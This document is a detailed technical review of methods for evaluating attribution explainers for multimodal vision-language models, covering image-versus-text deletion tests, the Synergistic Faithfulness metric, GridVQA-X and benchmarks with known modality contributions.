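A modality share can show how much an X-ray contributed to a diagnosis, but not which part of the X-ray mattered. Many explainers therefore give an attribution to each image patch and word. Evaluators usually score these attributions one modality at a time. They delete the top-ranked patches with the text intact, then the top-ranked words with the image intact.

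### Why deleting from one modality can fail

An input is redundant if, for example, the report already states what the X-ray shows and either one alone gives the diagnosis a score of 1. Deleting the patches that show the disease doesn't change the score, because the report still contains the answer, so the deletion area is 1, the worst possible result. Insertion starts from a blurred image and a complete report, so the score is 1 from the first step and the insertion area is 1, the best possible result. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) point out in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that a perfect explainer and a random one get identical results on such an input.

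The flat curve accurately reflects the model's behavior, since the diagnosis doesn't depend on those patches while the report is present, but it gives no basis for choosing between two explainers.

Ky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treat the human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation, and deleting the patches inside it hardly affects the model's confidence. This example is ambiguous, because if the model answered from the question alone, a faithful explanation would give the box no importance.

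### Rankings by image and by text

Ky and colleagues tested eight explainers and a random control on three vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. The questions came from RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, and from CVBench and MMStar, which are multiple-choice. They chose these datasets because the datasets' designers had tried to prevent models from answering without the picture.

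Each explainer's score was its insertion area minus its deletion area, calculated once for the image and once for the text. Kendall's tau between the image and text rankings was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, where 27 of the 36 pairs of explainers had the same order in both rankings.

The overall figure of −0.06 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Averaging the paper's published scores over the three models reproduces the values for RePOPE and MMStar and gives 0.39 for CVBench. Averaging the three dataset averages equally gives 0.44, so −0.06 must come from another way of pooling the results.

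The random control also looks wrong in one case. A random ranking should score about zero, because adding words in random order and removing them in random order leave the model with similar selections of words. The control's text score was close to zero in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but −0.633 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE. The software may have reused one "random" order for many similarly worded questions.

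An explainer can find the right patches and the wrong words, so low agreement between the two rankings wouldn't prove that either test had failed. The image scores for Qwen2.5-VL are better evidence of failure. They lay between −0.005 and 0.008 for every method on every dataset, so the test could not distinguish any explainer from random. Redundancy would produce this result, but so would eight explainers that all ranked the patches badly. The same test did separate the methods on InternVL. Rollout, which combines attention weights from successive layers, scored 0.211 on RePOPE, compared with −0.004 for random.

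### Scoring the joint effect

Ky and colleagues propose a replacement called Synergistic Faithfulness, which compares removing parts of both modalities at once with removing them separately. The model's score is F for the complete input, A after removing the top-ranked share k of the patches, B after removing the same share of the words instead, and J after removing both.

If the model needs both parts, removing either one already destroys the prediction, so the two separate falls add up to more than the joint fall. The excess is

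removal synergy = (F − A) + (F − B) − (F − J) = J − A − B + F

Insertion works in the opposite direction. The evaluator starts with everything masked, which gives a score of E, and reveals the top patches (A′), the top words (B′) or both (J′). The synergy is the amount by which the joint rise exceeds the separate rises:

insertion synergy = (J′ − E) − (A′ − E) − (B′ − E) = J′ − A′ − B′ + E

Both formulas give the interaction from the three-mechanism example, but for parts of the image and text instead of the whole. Synergistic Faithfulness averages the two over values of k from 0 to 1. Ky and colleagues mask patches by blurring them heavily and mask words by replacing them with a padding token. Each value of k takes six runs of the model.

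They validated the score against the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between two features over the possible sets of other features present. Calculating the index for every patch and word is impossible, so they reduced each input to eight groups: the top patches, the top words, and six mixtures of the remaining patches and words. That leaves 256 combinations. On 200 inputs, the rank correlation between the index and the new score was 0.92. The new score took 11 seconds per input, compared with 281 seconds for the index.

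With eight groups, the index gives equal weight to seven levels of background, from none of the six mixtures present to all of them. Synergistic Faithfulness uses only the two extremes. The high correlation between the two supports this shortcut, but it doesn't show that either one measures faithfulness, because both calculate the interaction between the same top patches and top words. The correlation was 0.90 even for the random explainer.

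The table gives the average scores over the three models. Higher is better.

| Explainer | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Gradient × Rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
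| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The top three all use the model's attention. AttnLRP traces the output back through the network with special rules for the attention steps. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat random. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two mostly highlight conspicuous objects. When the question was how many scarves a picture contained, both highlighted a bright red mat.

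AttnLRP's lead over random explanations is statistically significant, but at 0.029 it is less than a quarter of the 0.13 standard deviation across inputs, so it is a weak guide to which explainer to trust for a single answer. The score depends more on the model than on the explainer. On RePOPE, random explanations of InternVL scored 0.126, higher than AttnLRP's 0.077 on Qwen2.5-VL. Integrated Gradients may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers used only five steps between the baseline and the input.

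### A test by hand

The following calculation, which Ky and colleagues do not report, applies their formula to two invented models. Each model takes an image with ten patches and a text with ten words, but only one patch and one word affect the output. The first model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise (synergy). The second outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise (redundancy).

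A perfect explainer ranks the important patch and word first in their lists, and a reversed explainer ranks them last. For the redundant model and the perfect explainer, removing either the top patch or the top word leaves a score of 1, and removing both leaves 0. The removal synergy is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the insertion synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The table shows results averaged over ten steps, from 10% to 100% of the features.

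| Test | Better | Model | Perfect | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove patches, text complete | Lower | Synergy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| | | Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add patches, text masked | Higher | Synergy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | Redundancy | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Remove patches and words together | Lower | Synergy | 0 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| | | Redundancy | 0 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Synergistic Faithfulness | Higher | Synergy | 1 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
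| | | Redundancy | −1 | −0.39 | −0.10 |

On the redundant input, Synergistic Faithfulness ranks the three explainers in exactly the wrong order. The perfect explainer gets the lowest possible score because it finds the redundant pair at the first step. If the model added separate contributions from the patch and the word, every explainer would score 0. The metric measures how well an explainer finds synergy, which is the same as faithfulness only if the model relies on synergy.

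The researchers could reply that they wanted to measure this. They asked whether the model "genuinely fuse[d]" the modalities, and they chose datasets meant to require both. They could also say that a negative score is informative, as negative values are in *MultiSHAP*.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies ranking explainers by their average score over inputs that may include redundant ones, because a correct explanation of a redundant input lowers the explainer's score. Taking the absolute value of the score for each input would correct the ranking in this example, and the evaluator could report the sign separately as a fact about the model. The additive case would still need another test.

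At the last step every feature is removed or revealed, regardless of the explainer, so part of each score depends only on the model. Evaluators should therefore report the difference between each explainer's score and the score in the random column for the same model.

### Scoring the interactions themselves

An explanation that gives a value to each feature and every pair of features can show whether an image patch and a word are synergistic or redundant. Baniecki and colleagues score such an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output when random patches and words are missing. The predicted output is the sum of a constant and the values of the features and pairs that are present. The score is the average squared error, much like infidelity, so lower is better.

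| Explanation | Patch | Word | Pair | Error, synergy | Error, redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for synergy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct for redundancy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best without a pair value | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These errors are calculated assuming that each feature is present half the time. The first two explanations use a constant of 0, and the last uses the best constant for each model. Unlike Synergistic Faithfulness, this measure gives the correct explanation the best score for both models.

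Baniecki and colleagues can also keep features with a higher probability, so that most inputs look normal to the model. But their explainer minimises the same error that the test measures, which gives it an advantage over others. The number of pairs is also an obstacle. An image with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs, and Ky and colleagues left out pairwise explainers as too slow for large models. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses a test that needs less computation, which deletes or inserts parts of one modality according to their interactions with the other.

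### Agarwal's three requirements

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews studies from 2020 to early 2024 and finds that researchers mostly evaluated multimodal explanations unsystematically. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) proposes three requirements that could serve as a standard. In its example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and notes. Separate explanations highlight the lungs in the X-ray and the word "cough" in the notes, although the model may have used only "cough".

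The first requirement, Granger modality influence, concerns what happens when the evaluator replaces a whole modality with a neutral input, such as a blank image. For each modality,

change in explanation ≥ α · (change in output) − β

where α is a positive constant and β is zero or a positive constant. If the diagnosis depends heavily on the X-ray, the explanation for the X-ray has to change when the X-ray is removed. Agarwal adds that if the model ignored the X-ray, the explanation should hardly change, but the inequality doesn't enforce this. With no change in output, the right side is −β, and every explainer passes. Catching the pneumonia shortcut would require an upper limit on the change in the explanation too.

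*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests a model's own account of which modalities it uses. The model first predicts the answer it would give with a different set of inputs. The researchers then supply those inputs and compare its actual answer with the prediction.

Agarwal calls the second requirement synergistic faithfulness, but it differs from the metric with that name. It requires that keeping only the highlighted parts of one modality leave the output nearly unchanged, and that removing them change it substantially. The other modalities stay complete in both tests. On a redundant input, every explainer, even a perfect one, therefore passes the first test and fails the second.

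The third requirement, unified stability, limits how much an explanation may change when a small change to the input leaves its meaning intact. The limit applies to the explanations for both the altered modality and the others. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph of a white dog left the model's caption the same, but the explainer now ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy". A stability test can reveal an erratic explainer, but an explainer that returned the same map for every input would also pass.

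Agarwal does not set the constants or score any explainers against the requirements. He calls for artificial tasks in which each modality's contribution is known. *GridVQA-X* (2026) is a framework for evaluating multimodal explainers.

### How LEMON is evaluated

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) extends LIME to several modalities by fitting one linear model to image patches, words and table entries together, with a penalty that can drop single features or a whole modality. A modality's share is the sum of its absolute weights divided by the total across all modalities.

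The rankings were tested by putting image and text features in a single list and removing them in order of importance. The table gives the average fall in the model's output and the number of model runs per explanation. DIME is an explainer that separates the effects of each modality from the interactions between modalities.

| Explainer | Fall, CLIP | Fall, LXMERT | Runs, CLIP | Runs, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
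| DIME | 1.279 | 1.412 | 180,857 | 263,610 |
| LEMON | 1.099 | 1.373 | 2,714 | 5,126 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.991 | 96,030 | 103,622 |

LEMON scored nearly as well as DIME with a small fraction of the computation. But Qin and colleagues did not include a random explainer, and the standard deviations for CLIP were above 2.5, so it is hard to judge these rankings.

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) included a random control for a model that predicts sentiment from several modalities. Removing the top-ranked positions lowered the predicted class's probability much more than removing random ones (areas of 0.137 and 0.024), so the ranking passed this test of dependence. It failed a test of sufficiency, because keeping only the top positions left the predicted intensity further from its original value than keeping random ones did (0.180 compared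 with 0.166).

Removing features in order does not test LEMON's modality shares, which depend on the sizes of the weights. Qin and colleagues report average shares of 68% for the image, 26% for the text and 6% for vital signs across 24 chest X-ray findings. They checked only the image evidence, by comparing it with areas radiologists had marked. The eight most important image regions typically covered 97% of the marked area, but only 41% of their weight fell inside it. Agreement with radiologists is evidence of plausibility, but it can't show whether 68% is the right share. The paper's introduction lists tests on synthetic data with known attributions, but its results include none.

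Like Shapley values, the shares can also fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy. For both invented models in the hand test, a linear fit gives the patch and the word equal weights, so LEMON would report a 50/50 split. In one real case, the model gave a patient a 97.7% probability of oedema, and LEMON assigned almost all the importance to the word "edema" in the clinical notes. That could mean that the model did not use the X-ray, or that the X-ray was redundant once the condition was in the notes, and a hospital would want to know which.

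### Choosing a test for each mechanism

Evaluators can score the model on an input with neither modality, with each one alone, and with both. Together, these scores show which mechanism is at work on that input, and therefore which test can distinguish a good explainer from a random one.

| Mechanism | Test to use | Test to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Only one modality affects the output | Remove features from that modality, and check that the explanation gives the other little importance | Synergistic Faithfulness, which is 0 for every explainer |
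| Additive | Remove features from each modality while the other stays complete | Synergistic Faithfulness, for the same reason |
| Synergy | Synergistic Faithfulness, or removal from one modality while the other stays complete | Adding features to one modality while the other is masked |
| Redundancy | Add features to one modality while the other is masked | Removal from one modality while the other stays complete |
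| Modalities that support different answers | Check which source the chosen answer matches | Any score that ignores the direction of the effect |

*VTK-Bench* (2026) uses the test in the last row. Each question has one answer that fits the image, one that fits the text and one that fits general knowledge, so the model's choice indicates which source it followed.

Removing patches and words together ranked the explainers correctly for both models in the hand test, so it is a sensible default when a dataset mixes mechanisms. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports insertion and deletion results for image patches alone and for patches and words together. A large gap between the two results on the same explanations is a reason to check for redundancy. Joint removal can't identify the mechanism, though. It also leaves the model with very little normal input, so the evaluator should repeat it with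 several replacement values.

Whole-modality runs can also miss a mix of synergy and redundancy within one input. If one patch is synergistic with a word and another patch is redundant with a different word, the two interactions may cancel out. To find them, the evaluator has to compute interaction values for patch-word pairs, which is practical only if the patches are first grouped into objects and the words into phrases.

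## Building benchmarks with known modality contributions

To test an explainer that reports how much an image and a text each contributed to a model's output, an evaluator needs a case where those contributions are known. This requires controlling the data, checking how the trained model uses it, and defining "contribution". If the evaluator skips any of these steps, the benchmark can mark a correct explanation wrong.

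### One formula with several right answers

Suppose an output is Y = X₁ + 10·X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and have equal variances. X₂ contributes 10/11, or 91%, when measured by coefficients, and 100/101, or 99%, when measured by variance, because variance grows with the square of the coefficient. If X₁ had 100 times the variance of X₂, X₂'s share would still be 91% by coefficient but only 50% by variance. For a single input with X₁ = 5 and X₂ = 0, X₁ contributes all of the output's change from a baseline of zero.

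Amit and colleagues used formulas like this one to validate their contribution score. They drew two independent Gaussian inputs with equal variances, combined them by five rules, and described the true contributions as "analytically known". Their score was split almost evenly between the inputs for a sum or a product, and it moved towards the input with the larger coefficient in the weighted sums. They concluded that the score captures true influence.

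The true values depend on the definition, however. The table gives X₂'s share under three definitions. The last, the share of unique information, is their own.

| Rule | By coefficient | By variance | By unique information |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 50% | 50% | 0/0 |
| X₁ + 10·X₂ | 90.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| X₁ + 100·X₂ | 99.0% | 99.99% | 100% |
| X₂ alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X₁ · X₂ | No separate coefficients | All interaction | 0/0 |

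The values in the last column follow from the pairings this definition permits, which preserve each input's own relation to Y. In the plain sum, both inputs have the same relation to Y, so one permitted pairing makes them identical. Neither input then has any unique information, so the share is 0/0. The same argument applies to the product. In X₁ + 10·X₂, a permitted pairing makes X₁ a noisy copy of X₂, so X₁ has no unique information and X₂'s share is 100%.

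This definition gives no true percentage for the sum, so an estimate near 50% can't be called accurate. The estimate probably reflects small errors from sampling and clustering the inputs, which are about equal for the two inputs because the rule treats both alike. The tests show that the score moves in the right direction when one input dominates, but not that its percentages are correct.

Logic rules avoid this problem because their redundancy, uniqueness and synergy have exact values. Yang and colleagues used them to check their estimator. For one mixture of rules, the second input has 0.50 bits of unique information and the two inputs together have 0.50 bits of synergy. Their estimator gave 0.48 and 0.50, while an earlier one gave 0.37 and 0.55. They also built datasets with preset proportions, such as a quarter of the examples showing uniqueness and three quarters showing synergy. The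 correct answers in these tests are matters of degree, but they describe the data, and a network trained on that data might use the inputs differently.

### Simulated patients

Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, trained models on simulated patients. Each patient has two sets of measurements, one representing a tissue slide and the other a gene-activity profile. Both sets are weighted sums of hidden variables plus noise. Each hidden variable represents biology that appears in both sets, biology that appears in only one, or batch effects, which are technical differences between groups of samples.

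A coefficient α sets how strongly a chosen hidden variable determines the patient's label. At α values of 0.25, 0.50, 0.80 and 1.10, the variable accounts for about 20%, 50%, 72% and 83% of the label's variance. These percentages fit the formula α²/(α² + 0.25), so the simulator's contributions are shares of variance. Dividing α by the sum of α and the noise coefficient, 0.5, would instead give 33%, 50%, 62% and 69%.

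The researchers used the simulator to test DECAT, a procedure that classifies a model's predictions as based on shared biology, biology in one modality, batch effects or no signal. It can also return "indeterminate". They trained 2,555 representations without labels and ran 589,050 evaluations. When the labels depended on none of the hidden variables, DECAT correctly reported no signal in 94% to 97% of cases.

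DECAT falsely reported shared biology more often when the signal was stronger. With CCA, a method that does not separate shared from modality-specific information, the false-report rate rose from 1% to 24% as the signal's share of the label variance rose from 20% to 83%. The rate also rose from near zero with 50 patients to 22% with 1,000, because more data made a signal easier to detect but did not help identify its source. The rate stayed near zero for models that separate the two kinds of information, often because DECAT returned "indeterminate".

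Part of this result follows from DECAT's rules. When a model has only one combined representation, DECAT skips the step that locates a signal, so it can never correctly report single-modality biology for that model. The simulator's answers also describe the labels rather than the trained representation. If training had discarded the slide-specific variables, "no signal" would be true of the representation, but the benchmark would count it as an error. An evaluator could check for this by trying to predict each hidden variable from the representation.

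### Classifiers that need only one input

Hasić and colleagues built classifiers with a known dominant modality. They paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing another number, chosen independently. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture, with 95.4% accuracy, and another learned to report the number in the text, with 100% accuracy. Because the two numbers were independent, each classifier must have used the right input.

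The researchers then explained 100 predictions from each classifier. The table shows the average share of importance each explainer assigned to the image, and how often it ranked the right modality first. CMA is the researchers' own method, based on the prediction-changing edits they used for the skin cases. EAGLE searches for evidence that is sufficient and necessary for an output, and MultiViz is a toolkit for visualising multimodal models.

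| Explainer | Image share, picture classifier | Image share, text classifier | Right modality first, picture classifier | Right modality first, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 30.7% | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 26.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
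| Input × Gradient | 83.9% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 12.0% |

Input × Gradient would have looked excellent in a test with only the picture classifier. It assigns more importance to the image for both classifiers, and its image share changes by only 7 percentage points between them, compared with 89 for InterSHAP. An explainer that always ranked the image first would score 100% on the picture classifier and 0% on the other. MM-SHAP changes its image share by 10 points in the right direction but assigns more importance to the text for both classifiers.

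InterSHAP and CMA got perfect results on a fairly easy test. Both methods replace whole modalities, and replacing the text changes nothing if a classifier ignores it. A harder test would use a model that relies on both inputs in known, unequal amounts. We also can't tell from the picture classifier whether CMA's shares of 4.9% for the text and 7.3% for the interaction are errors, because the text might slightly change the model score without helping to identify the digit.

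Hasić and colleagues also trained a balanced classifier, which outputs both numbers, and corrupted one of its inputs in steps of 10%. The share CMA assigned to the corrupted modality fell towards zero. But the correct share at 50% corruption is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that the result at 100% is zero by construction.

Their tests with planted shortcuts include a better check of the model. The researchers marked some digit images with a small square in the corner, inserted a line that gave away the class in some text records, and stamped a hospital code on some chest X-rays. They then presented each shortcut with evidence for a different class. The models followed the corner square in 83% of cases, the text line in 77% and the hospital code in 97%. The researchers tested explanations only on predictions that had followed a shortcut, so they knew what had driven each prediction.

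CMA located the image shortcuts well. Its overlap with the marked area, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.97 for the corner square and 0.84 for the hospital code. The next-best method scored 0.56 and 0.15. But the selection of inputs may have favoured CMA, which searches for edits that change the prediction. In the predictions that the researchers kept, the shortcut had overridden the other evidence, so removing it would probably change the prediction.

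### Two models with different reasoning

In *GridVQA-X*, the researchers control how a model reasons as well as which inputs it needs. Each picture is a grid of coloured shapes. Most questions ask about target objects by their position relative to other objects, called anchors, as in "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The generator has four settings:

- **Depth:** the question refers to one, two or three anchors.
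- **Question type:** the question identifies objects by shape, by colour or by both. Some questions ignore position, and others compare two counts.
- **Form:** the answer is a number, or yes or no.
- **Density:** the grid is sparse or crowded.

The generator places the anchors, finds the cells that satisfy every condition in the question, and puts the targets there. It then fills the rest of the grid. In the pure dataset, it adds lookalikes of the targets in cells that satisfy all but one of the conditions. In the shortcut dataset, it puts no lookalikes outside the correct region, so a model can ignore position and still answer correctly.

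Suppose the question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green star?" and the correct answer is 3.

| What the model counts | Pure dataset | Shortcut dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares that meet both conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Red squares left of the circle | 4 | 3 |
| Red squares above the star | 4 | 3 |
| All red squares | 5 | 3 |

The researchers trained the same type of network, MDETR, on each dataset, first to locate the objects named in a phrase and then to answer questions. The shortcut model correctly answered 100% of the questions in its own dataset but only 49% of those in the pure dataset. Averaging the published accuracies by question type shows where it failed.

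| Questions in the pure dataset | Spatial model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| No positions | 100% | 100% |
| Comparing two counts | 99.7% | 94% |
| Positions, counting | 100% | 11% |
| Positions, yes or no | 100% | 53% |

The check is convincing for questions about position. The 53% in the last row is close to chance because a model that ignores position will usually find a lookalike and answer "yes". When position is irrelevant, counting every red square is the right method, so there is no reason to expect the two models to differ. An explainer that treats the models alike on these questions is not making an error, so a comparison should exclude the questions.

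The pure dataset makes shortcuts unreliable rather than impossible, although the researchers describe its design as a mathematical guarantee. In their checks, counting all the lookalikes gives the right answer 36% of the time. In one group of crowded grids with two anchors, ignoring one anchor works for 16% to 17% of counting questions. These shortcuts succeed too rarely to explain the spatial model's near-perfect accuracy, so it must usually take account of position. Existing vision-language models would not have worked as the spatial model. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, answered only 20% of counting questions correctly when the grid was sparse and the question described one anchor by shape and colour.

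### Why equal scores do not show blindness

The researchers scored heatmaps by relevance mass, the share of total importance that falls on the targets and anchors. MultiViz averaged about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP, which calculates interactions between image patches and words, averaged 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. The researchers conclude that MultiViz cannot distinguish the models and that MultiSHAP favours the shortcut.

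Neither conclusion follows, because each model was scored on its own dataset. A perfect explanation of the spatial model highlights the targets and anchors and scores 1. A perfect explanation of the shortcut model highlights every red square, and it also scores 1 because every red square in the shortcut dataset is a target. A perfect explainer would therefore score the same on both models. MultiSHAP may have scored higher on the shortcut model simply because the pictures in that dataset have no lookalikes elsewhere in them.

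Showing both models the same pure picture would distinguish them. The picture in the example above contains three targets, two anchors and two lookalikes. A perfect explanation of the spatial model still scores 1, but a perfect explanation of the shortcut model divides importance equally among the five red squares and scores 3/5, or 0.60. *GridVQA-X* includes this setting, but the averages of 0.616 and 0.689 do not come from it.

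Relevance mass also needs a control map that spreads importance evenly over the picture. That map's score equals the share of the picture covered by targets and anchors, so 0.44 is somewhat better than the control if they cover 30% and no better if they cover 44%. The researchers report no such control, although the size of the target area clearly affects their results. On counting questions without positions, the relevance mass of DIME, another explainer, rose from 27% in sparse grids to 41% in crowded ones, while its overlap with the correct objects stayed at 27% to 29%.

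MultiSHAP's clearest apparent failure is that it highlighted lookalikes even for the spatial model. The researchers call any importance on such objects unfaithful because altering them cannot change the answer. That is true when a lookalike is removed from the complete picture, but MultiSHAP averages over inputs with other parts missing. If the blue circle is missing, even the spatial model may count every red square, so the lookalikes would deserve some credit under MultiSHAP's definition. The proof also rules out importance for too many objects, since recolouring an unrelated shape inside the correct region can turn it into another target and change the count.

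Redundant objects also complicate yes-or-no questions. If three red squares each satisfy the conditions, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so an explainer that removes one object at a time would correctly find no effect from any of them.

### Whether more anchors mean more interaction

The benchmark also tests EMAP and InterSHAP, which measure the interaction between the whole picture and the whole question. For the shortcut model, EMAP attributed about 60% of the predictive power to interaction. The researchers call this a hallucination because the model only matches colours and shapes.

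Matching colours and shapes to a question still requires both inputs. Suppose a model counts objects and ignores their positions:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| "How many red squares?" | 3 | 1 |
| "How many blue circles?" | 1 | 3 |

The closest sum of a question part and a picture part is 2 in every cell, so all the variation comes from interaction. EMAP's 60% may therefore be right. *GridVQA-X* calls the shortcut "cross-modal" in most places but "unimodal" where it describes the accuracy check. The result shows that EMAP can't distinguish spatial reasoning from simple matching, but EMAP is only meant to detect interaction.

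The second test requires the interaction score to rise with each added anchor for the spatial model and stay level for the shortcut model. On counting questions that described objects by colour and shape, EMAP's score for the spatial model fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and InterSHAP's fell from 0.921 to 0.629. The researchers treat both declines as failures.

Interaction does not have to rise with depth, though they assume it does. If we replace the questions in the table above with longer ones that refer to three anchors and have the same answers, the scores don't change, and all the variation still comes from interaction. The extra anchors add relations between objects within the picture, and a method that treats the picture as a single unit does not count those relations.

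The decline may have occurred because fewer cells qualify when a question has more conditions, so the counts may vary less and be easier to guess without the picture. In one group of three-anchor questions, 37% of the answers were "1". It is also somewhat unclear what was calculated. The appendix describes EMAP correctly, but the main text describes a different method, a search for the smallest change that alters a classification.

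The paired models are the most useful part of the benchmark. Other researchers could reuse them, giving both models the same pictures and using a uniform map as a control. Each model's method of reasoning is known, but the percentage contributed by the image or the text is not.

### What models say they need

A vision-language model can also state in words which inputs it needs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* compares such statements with the behaviour of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answers from one input, predicts what it would answer if it also had the missing input, and states whether the available input is sufficient.

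They used four tasks. In one, the model identifies a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two come from IsoBench, which presents the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. The last, GoldenView, consists of questions about driving with six camera views, split into two sets of three, and only one set contains the evidence. The table gives medians across models and choices of missing input.

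| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| IsoBench, whether a function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| IsoBench, maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| GoldenView | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. On the film task, the models' warnings that an input was insufficient were usually right, since the answer changed in a median of 77.6% of those cases. But only 13.9% of the answers that changed had come with such a warning.

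The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. They used a strict rule that counted two sets of genres as different if a single genre differed, but a looser rule still gave a change rate of 62.9%. Asking for a self-report can itself alter an answer, so they repeated the comparison with the same prompt format on both sides and found a change rate of 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on the format. The models' predictions did depend partly on a remark in the prompt that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing it raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0% for the two models tested, which is still well below the actual rate.

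The IsoBench results also show why you can't tell from a benchmark's data how much each modality contributes to a model's answers. The text and picture contain the same information, but the models could not read both equally well, and restoring the text changed up to 82% of a model's answers.

The researchers gave models both inputs and asked what answer each one alone would have supported. On the maximum-flow problems, the models claimed either input alone was enough in 88.3% of cases, but this was true in only 54.6%. On film genres, they said neither input alone was enough in 14.3% of cases, when the actual figure was 38.0%.

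On GoldenView, the models' claims agreed with human annotations of the decisive cameras more closely than their behaviour did. When a claim singled out one set of cameras, it was the annotated set 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when running the model on each set alone singled one out. Scoring the claims against the annotations would therefore have made them look more faithful than they were. The test is small, with only 55 questions, but it is a reason not to treat annotated evidence as the correct answer to which evidence a model needs.

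### A building procedure

The following procedure uses an invented task. A picture shows one of two symbols, coded as a = 1 or a = −1, and a text contains one of two words, coded as b = 1 or b = −1.

1. Choose the definition and calculate the intended answer. Let the target output be 2a + b + 2ab. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance shares are proportional to the squared weights, 4, 1 and 4. The picture alone contributes 44%, the text alone 11% and the interaction 44%.
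2. Generate the data. Draw a and b independently, and vary the backgrounds and the other words independently of both, so that nothing else predicts the output.
3. Train several networks from different random starting weights.
4. Measure what each network does. Run it on all four combinations, using many new pictures and texts for each, and average the outputs.

| Picture (a) | Text (b) | Intended output | Trained network |
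|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −2.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |

The network's average output is 1.8 when a = 1 and −1.8 when a = −1, so its weight for the picture is half the difference, 1.8. The same calculation gives 1.0 for the text. The interaction weight is (4.4 + 0.8 + 2.4 − 1.2) / 4 = 1.6. The picture, text and interaction therefore account for 48%, 15% and 38% of the output's variance. Evaluators should grade explainers of this network against these figures rather than the intended 44%, 11% and 44%.

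5. Change things that should not matter, such as the background, while keeping a and b fixed. If the output moves, the picture also contributes in a way that the three weights leave out.
6. Repeat the process with other weights, so that the picture's share ranges from 0% to 100% and the interaction is sometimes negative. Keep the signed weights, because variance shares hide the sign.
7. Add a third modality, coded as c. There are now eight combinations and seven weights: three for single modalities, three for pairs and one for all three together. Include a case such as the target abc, where every single modality and every pair has an average effect of zero. An explainer that reports only pairs would find nothing. Five modalities would need 32 combinations.
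8. Score every explainer on the same inputs for all the networks. Include a uniform map, a random explainer and one that always names the same modality.

Existing studies cover different parts of this procedure.

| Study | Trained model checked by changing its inputs | Graded contributions | Three or more modalities with known contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues, Gaussian formulas | No trained model | Yes, but the definition changes the answer | No |
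| Yang and colleagues, logic rules and mixtures | No | Yes, in the data | No |
| Steiner and colleagues, simulated patients | No | Yes, in the labels | No |
| Hasić and colleagues, biased classifiers | For planted shortcuts | No | No |
| *GridVQA-X* | By accuracy on the pure dataset | No | No |
| *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* | Yes, by removing and restoring whole inputs | No | No |

None of these studies tests explainers on a trained model whose graded contributions the researchers have confirmed by intervention, and none includes three or more modalities with known contributions. The graded test should be easier to add because Hasić and colleagues' pictures and text records already contain two independent numbers. Researchers could train a network to output a weighted combination of them and then measure the weights it learned.
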